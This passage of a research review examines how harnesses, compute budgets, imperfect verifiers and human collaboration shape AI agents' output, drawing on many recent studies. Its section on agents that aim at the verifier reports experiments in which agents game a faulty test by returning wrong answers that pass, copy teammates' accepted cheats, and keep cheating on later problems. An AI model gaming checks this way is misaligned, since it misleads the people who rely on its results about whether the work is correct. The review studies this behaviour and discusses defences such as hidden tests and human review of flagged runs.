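*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three harnesses and five models on research questions that need web browsing and file reading. Before collecting data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their harness. On the harder questions, the choice of harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points when runs affected by a software fault were excluded, or by 14 when those runs were counted as failures. GPT-5.5's score changed by only 6. The prediction failed, but Opus's weakest harness also had a different web tool from the others, so the difference in web access may explain some of the 28 points.

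Harnesses may also change which tasks a model can solve, but some of the difference between them could be run-to-run variation. In *ReCreate* (2026), one model solved 147 software issues in the best of five harnesses and 184 in at least one of them, but only 52 in all five. On the analog benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 34 passes per run with a single harness but passed 48 tasks at least once in three runs. To separate the two effects, the tasks solved across five harnesses should be compared with those solved across five runs of the best one.

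Task length does not seem to determine how much a harness helps, because elaborate harnesses added little in the 24-hour machine-learning runs. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers have trained their models heavily on issue repair, which leaves less for a harness to add. That would explain why harnesses still help with rebuilding programs. But Hu and colleagues tested open-weight models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so harnesses may add less to the best models of late 2026 than they measured.

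An experiment could settle whether harness gains are fading as models improve by running a light and an elaborate harness, with the same access, on two generations of one model. It would include familiar and unfamiliar long tasks, and raise the dollar budget until scores stopped rising. The gains would be fading if the final gap between the harnesses shrank with the newer model on both kinds of task, but not if it held or grew on the unfamiliar ones. If the light harness caught up with a larger budget, the elaborate one would only be a multiplier, and a buyer could compare its price with that of extra tokens.

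Most existing comparisons are too small to reliably detect a 5-point gap between harnesses. If results varied between runs as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's did on the analog tasks, detecting a gap of that size four times out of five would take about 1,250 runs of each harness. At that benchmark's cost of $14.63 per two-hour attempt, the runs would cost about $18,000 for each combination of model, harness and budget.

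### Compute for experiments

Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most of METR's NanoGPT runs, and other research agents have a similar cost breakdown. *Athanor* (2026) describes agents that spent four days improving a language model through further training, using $10,800 of GPU time and about $1,070 of tokens. A model that cost five times as much to run would have paid for itself if it had cut GPU time by 40 percent.

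How much an agent gets from its GPUs depends on which experiments it runs. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova et al., 2026) measured this with a simulated GPU that replays the timing and results of recorded training runs. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 had to decide which of nine optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training, met a standard for speed and accuracy. For eight of them, the first half hour of training was enough to show that they could not meet it. Opus still trained all nine to the end. It reached the right answer in 19 hours, while a careful schedule would have taken 4 hours. The run used about $2 of tokens and $520 of GPU time.

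Across eight models, 52 percent of GPU time went to necessary work, 22 percent went to unnecessary work, and 26 percent was idle. Telling agents to keep every GPU busy raised the share of unnecessary work from 21 to 26 percent in the runs that tested it. A harness made the agent plan which results would settle the question, then automatically stopped jobs that were no longer needed. It removed more than 80 percent of the extra time and, with most models, cost less than $15 in tokens per run.

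This is one of the clearest gains from a harness with strong models, but Pakhomov and colleagues selected their nine tasks from 28 designs partly because agents wasted time on them, so agents probably waste less time in ordinary research. In the *Athanor* project, GPUs were idle while waiting for their agents for less than 1 percent of GPU hours, although that figure doesn't include time spent on unnecessary experiments.

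Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, treat skill at choosing and interpreting experiments as a multiplier on experiment compute:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needed / GPU hours the model needed

Both numbers refer to the same score, the lower of the two final results. Models and human experts each had 40 hours on one H100 GPU for eight AI research tasks, and the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 relative to the best expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

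The best models' multiplier has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, but the ratio of their final scores to the experts' has doubled only every 14.6 months. Diminishing returns would produce this pattern, because an agent that reaches a given score in half the time may improve only a little in the remaining time.

The multiplier applies to experiments that run one after another, so a researcher can learn from each result before choosing the next. A larger cluster only allows more experiments at once. Ten GPUs for 4 hours and one GPU for 40 hours both provide 40 GPU hours. If each experiment takes 2 hours on one GPU, the ten GPUs allow 2 rounds of experiments and the single GPU allows 20.

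## How good must feedback be for more compute to help?

More compute allows an agent to make more attempts and run more experiments, but the extra results are useful only if feedback can distinguish the good ones from the bad. Tests, scoring programs and reviewers all make mistakes, and those mistakes matter most on tasks where an agent rarely succeeds.

### The limit set by an imperfect verifier

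Suppose an agent keeps trying until a verifier accepts one of its answers. Each attempt is right with probability p. The verifier accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, its false positive rate. An attempt is therefore right and accepted with probability pt, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f, which gives

probability that an accepted answer is right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

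The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. With more attempts, the verifier is more likely to accept something, but whatever it accepts is no more likely to be right.

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 5 percent of wrong ones. On a task where the agent is right 20 percent of the time, 83 percent of accepted answers are right (0.2/0.24). On a task where it is right 2 percent of the time, that falls to 29 percent (0.02/0.069). The agent needs about 4 attempts on average to get an answer accepted on the first task and about 14 on the second, so accepted answers are least reliable on the tasks that need a large budget. Given 100 tasks of each kind and an unlimited budget, the agent would eventually get an answer accepted on all 200, and about 112 of those answers would be right.

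The next table shows how low the false positive rate must be for 90 percent of accepted answers to be correct, assuming the verifier accepts every correct answer.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Highest false positive rate | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.8% | 4.5 |
| 2% | 0.23% | 45 |
| 0.2% | 0.022% | 450 |

If a task needs ten times as many attempts, the verifier must make mistakes about a tenth as often. Compute and feedback quality are therefore complements. Mathematics with a proof checker is the most favourable case. The checker accepts essentially no wrong proofs, so an agent can make thousands of attempts without making the result less reliable.

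### Tests on short programs

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested this limit on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks with a few tests each. The original tests served as the verifier, and a much larger set of hidden tests determined whether an accepted program was correct. Most models made at least 200 attempts at each HumanEval task and 50 at each MBPP task.

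Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Even with unlimited retries, several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the experiment. The formula predicts this higher error rate even if the tests catch the same share of every model's wrong programs, because weaker models have a lower p. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for Stroebl and colleagues' suggestion that weaker models write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. Many of the wrong programs were accepted because particular tasks had poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong.

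Extra attempts can do net harm if a wrong program that passes the tests is worse than no program. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with figures based on the model Llama 3.1 8B. In their example, 58 percent of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. The model writes a correct program 87 percent of the time on easy tasks and 13 percent of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. For 1,000 tasks, these figures imply the following results.

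| Attempt | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First | 559 | 110 |
| Second | 85 | 61 |
| Third | 28 | 39 |
| Fourth | 16 | 25 |

By the fourth attempt, the tests have accepted a program for almost every easy task, so nearly all the tasks left are hard. The agent is no worse at any given task than it was on its first attempt. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should stop after two attempts, even if attempts are free. If a wrong program does twice as much harm, the agent should stop after one attempt, and if it does ten times as much, the agent should not try at all.

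In the experiment, when harm was set at four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared. The best number varied more when harm was low. For some models, wrong answers became more common only slowly as attempts increased, so many more retries were worthwhile. The researchers found no obvious reason for this difference between models.

The models and tasks are old, so these numbers do not apply to the agents of late 2026. The formula still applies, but later work casts doubt on two of the experiment's simplifying assumptions: that a thorough enough test suite can show whether a program is good, and that the false positive rate stays the same whatever agents learn about the verifier.

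### Feedback as a guide

The formula covers only the use of feedback to select an answer. Feedback can also raise p by leading an agent to abandon an answer and look for another. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measured this second use by telling agents in half the runs whether each submission was right. The table shows the average gain from the first submission to the best one.

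| Benchmark | Gain with feedback (points) | Gain without feedback (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.2 | 9.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16.0 | 12.7 |
| HealthBench | 15.7 | 12.7 |
| TerminalBench | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| FrontierMath | 7.5 | 5.3 |

Feedback had a statistically significant effect on success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Agents could run code on the software and FrontierMath tasks, which gave them some feedback of their own and probably left less for the evaluator's feedback to add. That can't be the whole explanation, because feedback also made no significant difference on HealthBench, where agents had no tools.

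Feedback seems to have helped mostly by keeping agents searching. Agents that eventually succeeded did not reliably use fewer submissions with feedback than without it, and on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro they used slightly more. Feedback may have sped up progress on TerminalBench, where agents made 90 percent of their gain within 5 submissions with feedback and within 14 without it.

The 25-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam probably overstates the gain a user would see. An agent that learns its answer is wrong can rule it out and guess again, but someone who could give that feedback would usually know the answer already. McFadyen and colleagues consider perfect feedback most realistic where answers can be tested externally, such as by running code or checking a formal proof.

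The 9.3-point gain without feedback is also overstated, because the evaluator scored those runs by their best submission too. The experiment therefore measures how much feedback helps guide the agent, but not how much it helps choose which submission to keep.

### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

When output is a continuous score, a verifier's mistakes are lucky measurements. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes to a program and times each one once, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 2 seconds. If none of the changes has any effect, the best will still look about 5 seconds faster.

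Now suppose the changes do differ. Their real effects average zero and have a standard deviation of τ, the timing errors have a standard deviation of σ, and the agent times each of N changes n times. If both follow normal distributions, then

apparent gain of the best change = a_N · √(τ² + σ²/n)

real gain = apparent gain · τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

As before, a_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The fraction in the second line is the share of the variation in measured times that comes from real differences between the changes. With τ at 1 second and σ at 2 seconds, the results are as follows.

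| Changes tested | Timings of each | Total timings | Apparent gain (seconds) | Real gain (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 |

An agent that times each change once and reports the best result overstates its progress fivefold. Timing 25 changes four times each gives about the same real gain as timing 1,000 changes once each, with a tenth of the compute. Repeating each timing more than four times with the same compute leaves too few changes to choose from. This kind of error produced false gains in METR's NanoGPT results, which METR removed by repeating the measurements.

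Peer review of AI-written papers has the same problem. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes two trials in which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances. If a weak paper has a 10 percent chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88 percent chance of at least one acceptance.

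### Passing a test and being useful

Even a perfectly accurate test may measure only part of what a user wants. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR scored its work with tests that the agent could not see, written by the people who had originally done the tasks. Claude passed them on 38 percent of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points.

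METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's submissions and judged that none was ready to merge into the project without changes. Four had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not do its main job properly. Except for failures to do the main job, problems were about as common in submissions that passed as in those that failed. An agent that kept retrying until the tests passed would therefore have had little reason to fix these other problems.

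The work still had value. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to finish a submission that passed, about a third of the average time the original developers took for the whole task. The estimates are rough judgements by people who had not written the original code.

In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because reviewers can be inconsistent, the maintainers also judged 47 human-written changes that the projects had already adopted, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR treated that 68 percent acceptance rate as a full score.

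On this scale, the share of AI changes that maintainers accepted was on average 24 points lower than the share that passed the tests. About 56 percent passed, so only about 32 percent were good enough for the maintainers. Valid changes rarely failed the tests. When maintainers looked at changes that had failed, they found a valid one on only 1 of 27 issues.

In the formula, p is about 0.32, t is close to 1 and f is about 0.35. If those figures applied to every attempt, an agent that retried until it passed would deliver acceptable work 57 percent of the time. On harder issues, where only one attempt in 20 is acceptable, that would fall to 13 percent. The calculation is only a rough guide because it treats all models and issues alike, but a false positive rate near 35 percent would waste most of a large retry budget.

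Better instructions might lower that rate. Maintainers rejected some changes because they did not work or broke other code, but they rejected many only for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. The agents also had one attempt and no reviewer comments, while human developers usually revise their work. METR therefore does not interpret the gap as a basic limit on what agents can do.

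### Agents that aim at the verifier

The false positive rate also depends on what agents know about the verifier. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents were instructed not to work around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. A program that passed was therefore almost always a cheat, typically written to return the wrong answer.

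Most of the 17 experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. When agents could see a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, 94 percent cheated if the file contained a cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent if it contained only honest work. Describing the verifier also increased cheating. Of 68 lone agents who read that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who didn't read this and worked in teams with an empty file.

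A better verifier only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer that read each program approved just 1 of 172 cheats. But 172 agents then saw the cheat in the file, almost always marked as rejected, and 59 of them cheated too. The rejected program still gave them a working method for passing the test.

This weakens the verifier limit's assumption that f is constant. The agent in the earlier example is right 20 percent of the time, and the tests accept 5 percent of its wrong answers. If it learns a cheat that always passes and uses it in half of the cases it would otherwise get wrong, f rises from 5 to about 53 percent, and the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 83 to 32 percent. Feedback that was good enough for one agent can therefore become too weak for a team that shares its results.

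Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels showing whether it had been accepted or rejected. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three more rounds, but only to 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

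Warnings worked much better when a cheat had not already been approved. Given the same warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82 percent copied one marked as accepted. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent.

The habit also carried over to new work. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a second problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39 percent of the time if the first agent had seen a cheat accepted and 32 percent if not. Fresh runs may therefore carry over less cheating than one long session, an advantage that comparing test scores cannot reveal.

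These rates are probably much higher than in ordinary work, because no program could pass without cheating and the researcher planted the first cheat in most experiments. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Models also differ. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may not do the same, since Vaid cites another experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

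Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Human review is another defence. When METR measures time horizons, it uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people then examine the flagged runs. This helps explain why one evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, although the runs themselves should take only about a day.

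### Will open-ended work stay behind?

If agents improve fastest on tasks where accurate feedback is easy to get, their performance on tasks that only an expert can judge may fall further behind. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of task. Their main evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of API credit and access to GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6.

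Good feedback raises the return on compute only if an agent can act on it. A shortage of feedback was not the agents' main problem. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults the authors later found. Through dozens of revisions, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of redesigning the experiments, and they abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. More compute would probably have helped little, since neither agent used up its budget.

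The study is small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and a repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness had a similar result. These results are reasonable evidence of a gap in the summer of 2026, but one set of results cannot show that the gap is growing.

In METR's data from mid-2024 to September 2025, acceptance by maintainers rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR counted only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). On one of the three projects, the gap between test scores and acceptance narrowed. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, which the tests did not measure.

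The gap may also close. In 2025, METR saw agents make partial progress on documentation and style, and suggested that language models could judge such qualities well enough for their judgments to be used to train other models. If so, open-ended work might lag by some months but improve at a similar pace. However, AI judges also produce false positives, and training against a lenient judge could teach agents to satisfy the judge without improving their work. The evidence so far does not establish that the gap is permanent or growing.

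Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations with newer models. A decisive test would give several generations of models the same kinds of task at several budgets, and have the results scored both automatically and by experts who did not know which work was human. If expert ratings kept rising with each generation after automatic scores had levelled off, progress on open-ended work would just be lagging behind. The gap between the two measures would be growing if automatic scores kept rising while expert ratings stayed flat.

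To find the cause, researchers could give some agents an expert's comments after every draft. If only those agents' ratings rose with budget, a lack of feedback would be limiting the work. The response to AI reviews in the two case studies suggests that neither group may improve. In that case, better feedback would not be enough, and the models would also need to be able to use it.

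## What people add when they work with agents

Paying an expert to comment on every draft of an agent's paper uses money that could instead buy more agent runs or pay the expert to do the research alone. To compare these options, researchers need a joint curve, which shows the output of a person and an agent working together at each level of combined cost.

### The joint curve

Let s(x_H, x_A) be the score that comes from spending x_H on people and x_A on agents. The joint curve gives the best score for a total budget of x:

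s_J(x) = the largest value of s(x_H, x_A) for which x_H + x_A = x

METR calls this the hybrid curve and expects it to lie above both separate curves if people use agents well. It cannot lie below them in that case, because the whole budget can always go to people alone or agents alone. In the earlier apple-picking example, splitting $500,000 between agents first and then people yields more improvements than spending it all on either. The hybrid curve would be higher still if agents also made people faster, or if people's advice kept agents from wasting effort.

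People's contribution is how far the output curve for people and agents working together lies above the curve for agents alone. Most trials compare people with and without AI, so they measure only what agents add.

In practice, a person working with an agent can do worse than a person working alone. Suppose a job takes a developer two hours alone. With an agent, the developer spends 20 minutes writing instructions and 40 minutes checking the result, and has to redo the job by hand 60 percent of the time. The expected time is 1 + 0.6 · 2 = 2.2 hours, or 10 percent longer than working alone. A developer who knew these odds would not use the agent, but people who overestimate AI, as in Qi and Wang's model, keep using it.

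### Early trials

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Measured against that same standard, pairs tended to do worse at making decisions and better at creating content. They also did better when people outperformed the AI and worse when the AI outperformed people, perhaps because people did not know when to defer to it. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, when the AI usually gave advice rather than acting as an agent.

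METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, typically taking an hour or two, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), but the developers believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster. With the tools of early 2025, developers doing short tasks in code they knew well therefore probably produced less in a given time with AI than without it.

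### Why the follow-up was hard to interpret

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. The original developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR considers these figures unreliable estimates of the current effect, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

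Some developers refused to take part in the trial. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Withholding a few such tasks can hide most of AI's effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, but if the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial will show no effect.

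The first trial may have had a milder version of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes withholding important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI.

Lower pay probably made the selection worse, since METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers also failed to finish tasks on which METR had forbidden AI, and others could not say how long a task took because they worked on something else while the agent ran. METR thinks the measured speedup is probably too low, but cannot say by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusts for missing tasks and developers and estimates a speedup of 20 percent, using assumptions that deliberately favor a high estimate.

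### What technical workers report

Surveys don't require taking AI away from anyone. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median reported increase in speed was 3x, while three differently worded questions about value had medians between 1.4x and 2x.

Speed can rise more than value because AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose a researcher used to spend a week on an analysis worth $5,000. With AI, the analysis takes half a week, and the researcher spends the other half building a dashboard that would have taken two weeks by hand but is worth only $1,000. The researcher now does three weeks' worth of work in one, but the value of a week's output has risen by only 20 percent.

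Even the value figures are probably too high. METR's own staff, who know how far developers misjudged their speed in 2025, gave lower estimates than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR was able to examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed.

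### A company that doubled its code changes

Company records show what people did with AI, although nobody assigned the tools at random. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured by merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues have accepted. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

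The records cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use it with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is a 46 percent gain in output. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, and most of the rest of the gain came with accumulated use. A short trial might therefore miss most of the benefit.

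The rest of the doubling happened across all developers at once in early 2026, and it is unclear from the data whether AI caused it. AI therefore increased pull requests by a factor of somewhere between 1.5 and 2.1. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gain was 44 percent in newer parts of the code, but only 12 percent in parts from before 2022, where it could be due to chance. The small gain in older code is consistent with the slowdown METR found in early 2025 among experienced developers working on their own established projects.

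Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code tokens rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times their earlier level. If the extra tokens caused the whole increase, the elasticity was about 0.18 (ln 1.7 / ln 20), and each additional pull request cost roughly $45 in tokens, which is still cheap compared with an engineer's time. Spending on agents can therefore be worthwhile even when the elasticity is low, as Cunningham argues.

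That price leaves out the work of reviewers. The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had twice the load. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. Because volume also rose, about nine times as many changes had no human review. The share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent, while the share on which reviewers left written comments fell from 39 to 21 percent.

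The company avoided a review bottleneck by accepting less human scrutiny. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the data do not cover outages or how hard the code will be to maintain, so problems from the lighter review may appear later.

Open-source AI projects show a less consistent change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses pull requests from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. Weighting the data by contributor removes this gap. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate was already only about 50 percent before agents came into use, and it then fell below 30 percent.

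Agents create some work for people outside the team that uses them. Scientific American describes engineers who help co-workers finish incomplete AI-written software, and open-source maintainers who lose time to poor AI-written submissions. A study that tracks only the people who use AI would count the extra code but miss this work.

### From written code to released software

A merged change still has to be released before users get it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three kinds of tool they studied: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

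| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a chain of production functions. At each stage, human effort combines with the output of the previous stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which corresponds to r = −3 in the constant-elasticity formula. If human effort stays fixed and both inputs have a weight of 0.5, even an unlimited supply of code raises the next stage's output by only 26 percent, because 0.5^(−1/3) is 1.26. Agents can raise output by more than this if they also take over some of the work at later stages.

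Not all of the decline is lost output. The largest fall is from lines of code to files, and longer code may do no more than shorter code. The next largest is from pull requests to projects, which means developers make more changes within each project. A release with twice as many improvements counts as one release, so the 30 percent figure could understate the gain.

Demirer and colleagues also examined the use of new apps in four marketplaces. New apps had become more common overall since mid-2025, but their total use in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. Neither source covers software that companies build for internal use. The matching also cannot rule out that developers adopt AI just as they begin a busy period.

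The two studies suggest that people limit output at different stages. In the company, more code reached the main program because automated review replaced some human work. On GitHub, pull requests rose 2.5 times but releases only 1.3 times, which suggests a further limit in finishing and releasing software. Neither study compares people working with agents to agents working alone, so neither measures how much people add.

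A further attempt to convert code into output starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors were producing eight times as much code. A July note from METR (2026) presents a calculation by the researcher Thomas Kwa, whose assumptions some colleagues dispute. Suppose coding took a share β of researchers' time before AI, AI makes coding g times as fast, and researchers then divide their time as well as possible. With an elasticity of substitution of σ between coding and other work, the overall gain in research output, U, and the rise in code output, M, are

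U = [β · g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ − 1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

With M at 8 and β, the share of researchers' time spent on coding, at 0.5, U is 2.7 when σ is 0.5 and 2.9 when σ is 2, so U hardly depends on σ in this range. It depends much more on β. If β is 0.25 and σ is 1, U is 1.7.

The result also assumes that every line of code is as useful as before. With the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated, U would be 2.5, but AI would have to make coding about 270 times as fast. More plausibly, part of the eightfold increase is code that researchers would not previously have thought worth writing, in which case their output rose by less.

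### Why inputs do not measure output

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how much the company's researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and a member at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Willison reads the company's chart as showing a median of about $50 a day in April and $150 in June. Agents now work 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they ran for less total time than people worked.

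These figures measure how quickly the inputs grew, but the same inputs can produce very different outputs. Four agents that spend a day repeating one another's mistakes use as many agent-workdays as four that each solve a problem that day. If a new model finished the same tasks in half the time, agent-workdays would fall by half with no loss of output.

Spending is also hard to interpret. If researchers stop spending when the last dollar returns one dollar of value, then by Cunningham's formula $600 of tokens is worth $1,200 if the elasticity is 0.5 and $6,000 if it is 0.1. But researchers do not pay for their own tokens, so they may spend well past that point.

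OpenAI acknowledges that the pace of research probably will not keep up with such measures. It reports a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but its computing power had also grown. A more informative finding is that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning also made up very little of what agents wrote. Both findings suggest that people still contribute direction, though some of the tasks might have succeeded without an intervention.

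METR has tried to measure output directly at another company, Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. The rate of improvement reflects what people, agents and computing power achieve together, so it does not show what people add. Outsiders also cannot fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

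### Counting the human cost

To place a pair on the joint curve, researchers need the cost of the person's effort as well as the agent's. The simplest record of that effort is the conversation itself. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, define the cost of a session as

C = tokens the user writes + 0.5 · tokens the agent writes

The agent's tokens have a lower weight because reading is faster than writing. A session's productivity is its quality minus its cost, both measured in standard deviations from the average for the task. A session one standard deviation above average in quality and two above in cost therefore scores −1.

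They applied this to travel planning, data analysis, literature reviews and data visualisation. Among travel plans with the highest quality rating, the cost ranged from 854 to 60,324, a 70-fold difference. More interaction was correlated with better literature reviews (0.55) but worse visualisations (−0.48). People who run into trouble also talk longer, so the second correlation does not show that talking longer made the visualisations worse.

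Imai and colleagues conclude that agents should clarify the task early, because the agent asked probing questions in 44 percent of its turns in the most productive quarter of sessions and 27 percent in the least productive quarter. Agents averaged 1.81 such questions per session in both groups, so the rate is higher in productive sessions largely because they are shorter. They are shorter partly because lower-cost sessions count as more productive. An experiment that varied how soon agents ask questions would be better evidence.

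Tokens are also an incomplete measure of a user's effort. A user may spend an hour checking a spreadsheet before typing "looks good", and the formula would count only those two words. Multiplying the user's time by their wage would include that hour, and the result could go on the same axis as the agent's bill.

How long a person keeps working with an agent depends partly on what their employer rewards. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two supervision policies. Under token-max, the supervisor asks for as much further work as possible. Under outcome-max, the supervisor aims for a correct result with as few resources as possible. On software repair, the two policies solved almost the same share of tasks (48.8 and 48.2 percent), but token-max used 21,100 tokens per task and outcome-max used 9,400. On hard tasks, however, token-max solved 39.8 percent and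 outcome-max only 25 percent.

Language models played the supervisors, so the experiment shows what such instructions do to agents and not how employees would behave. Outcome-max also has a flaw as a goal. It maximises solved tasks per dollar, so the supervisor should continue only if

extra success / extra cost > success so far / cost so far

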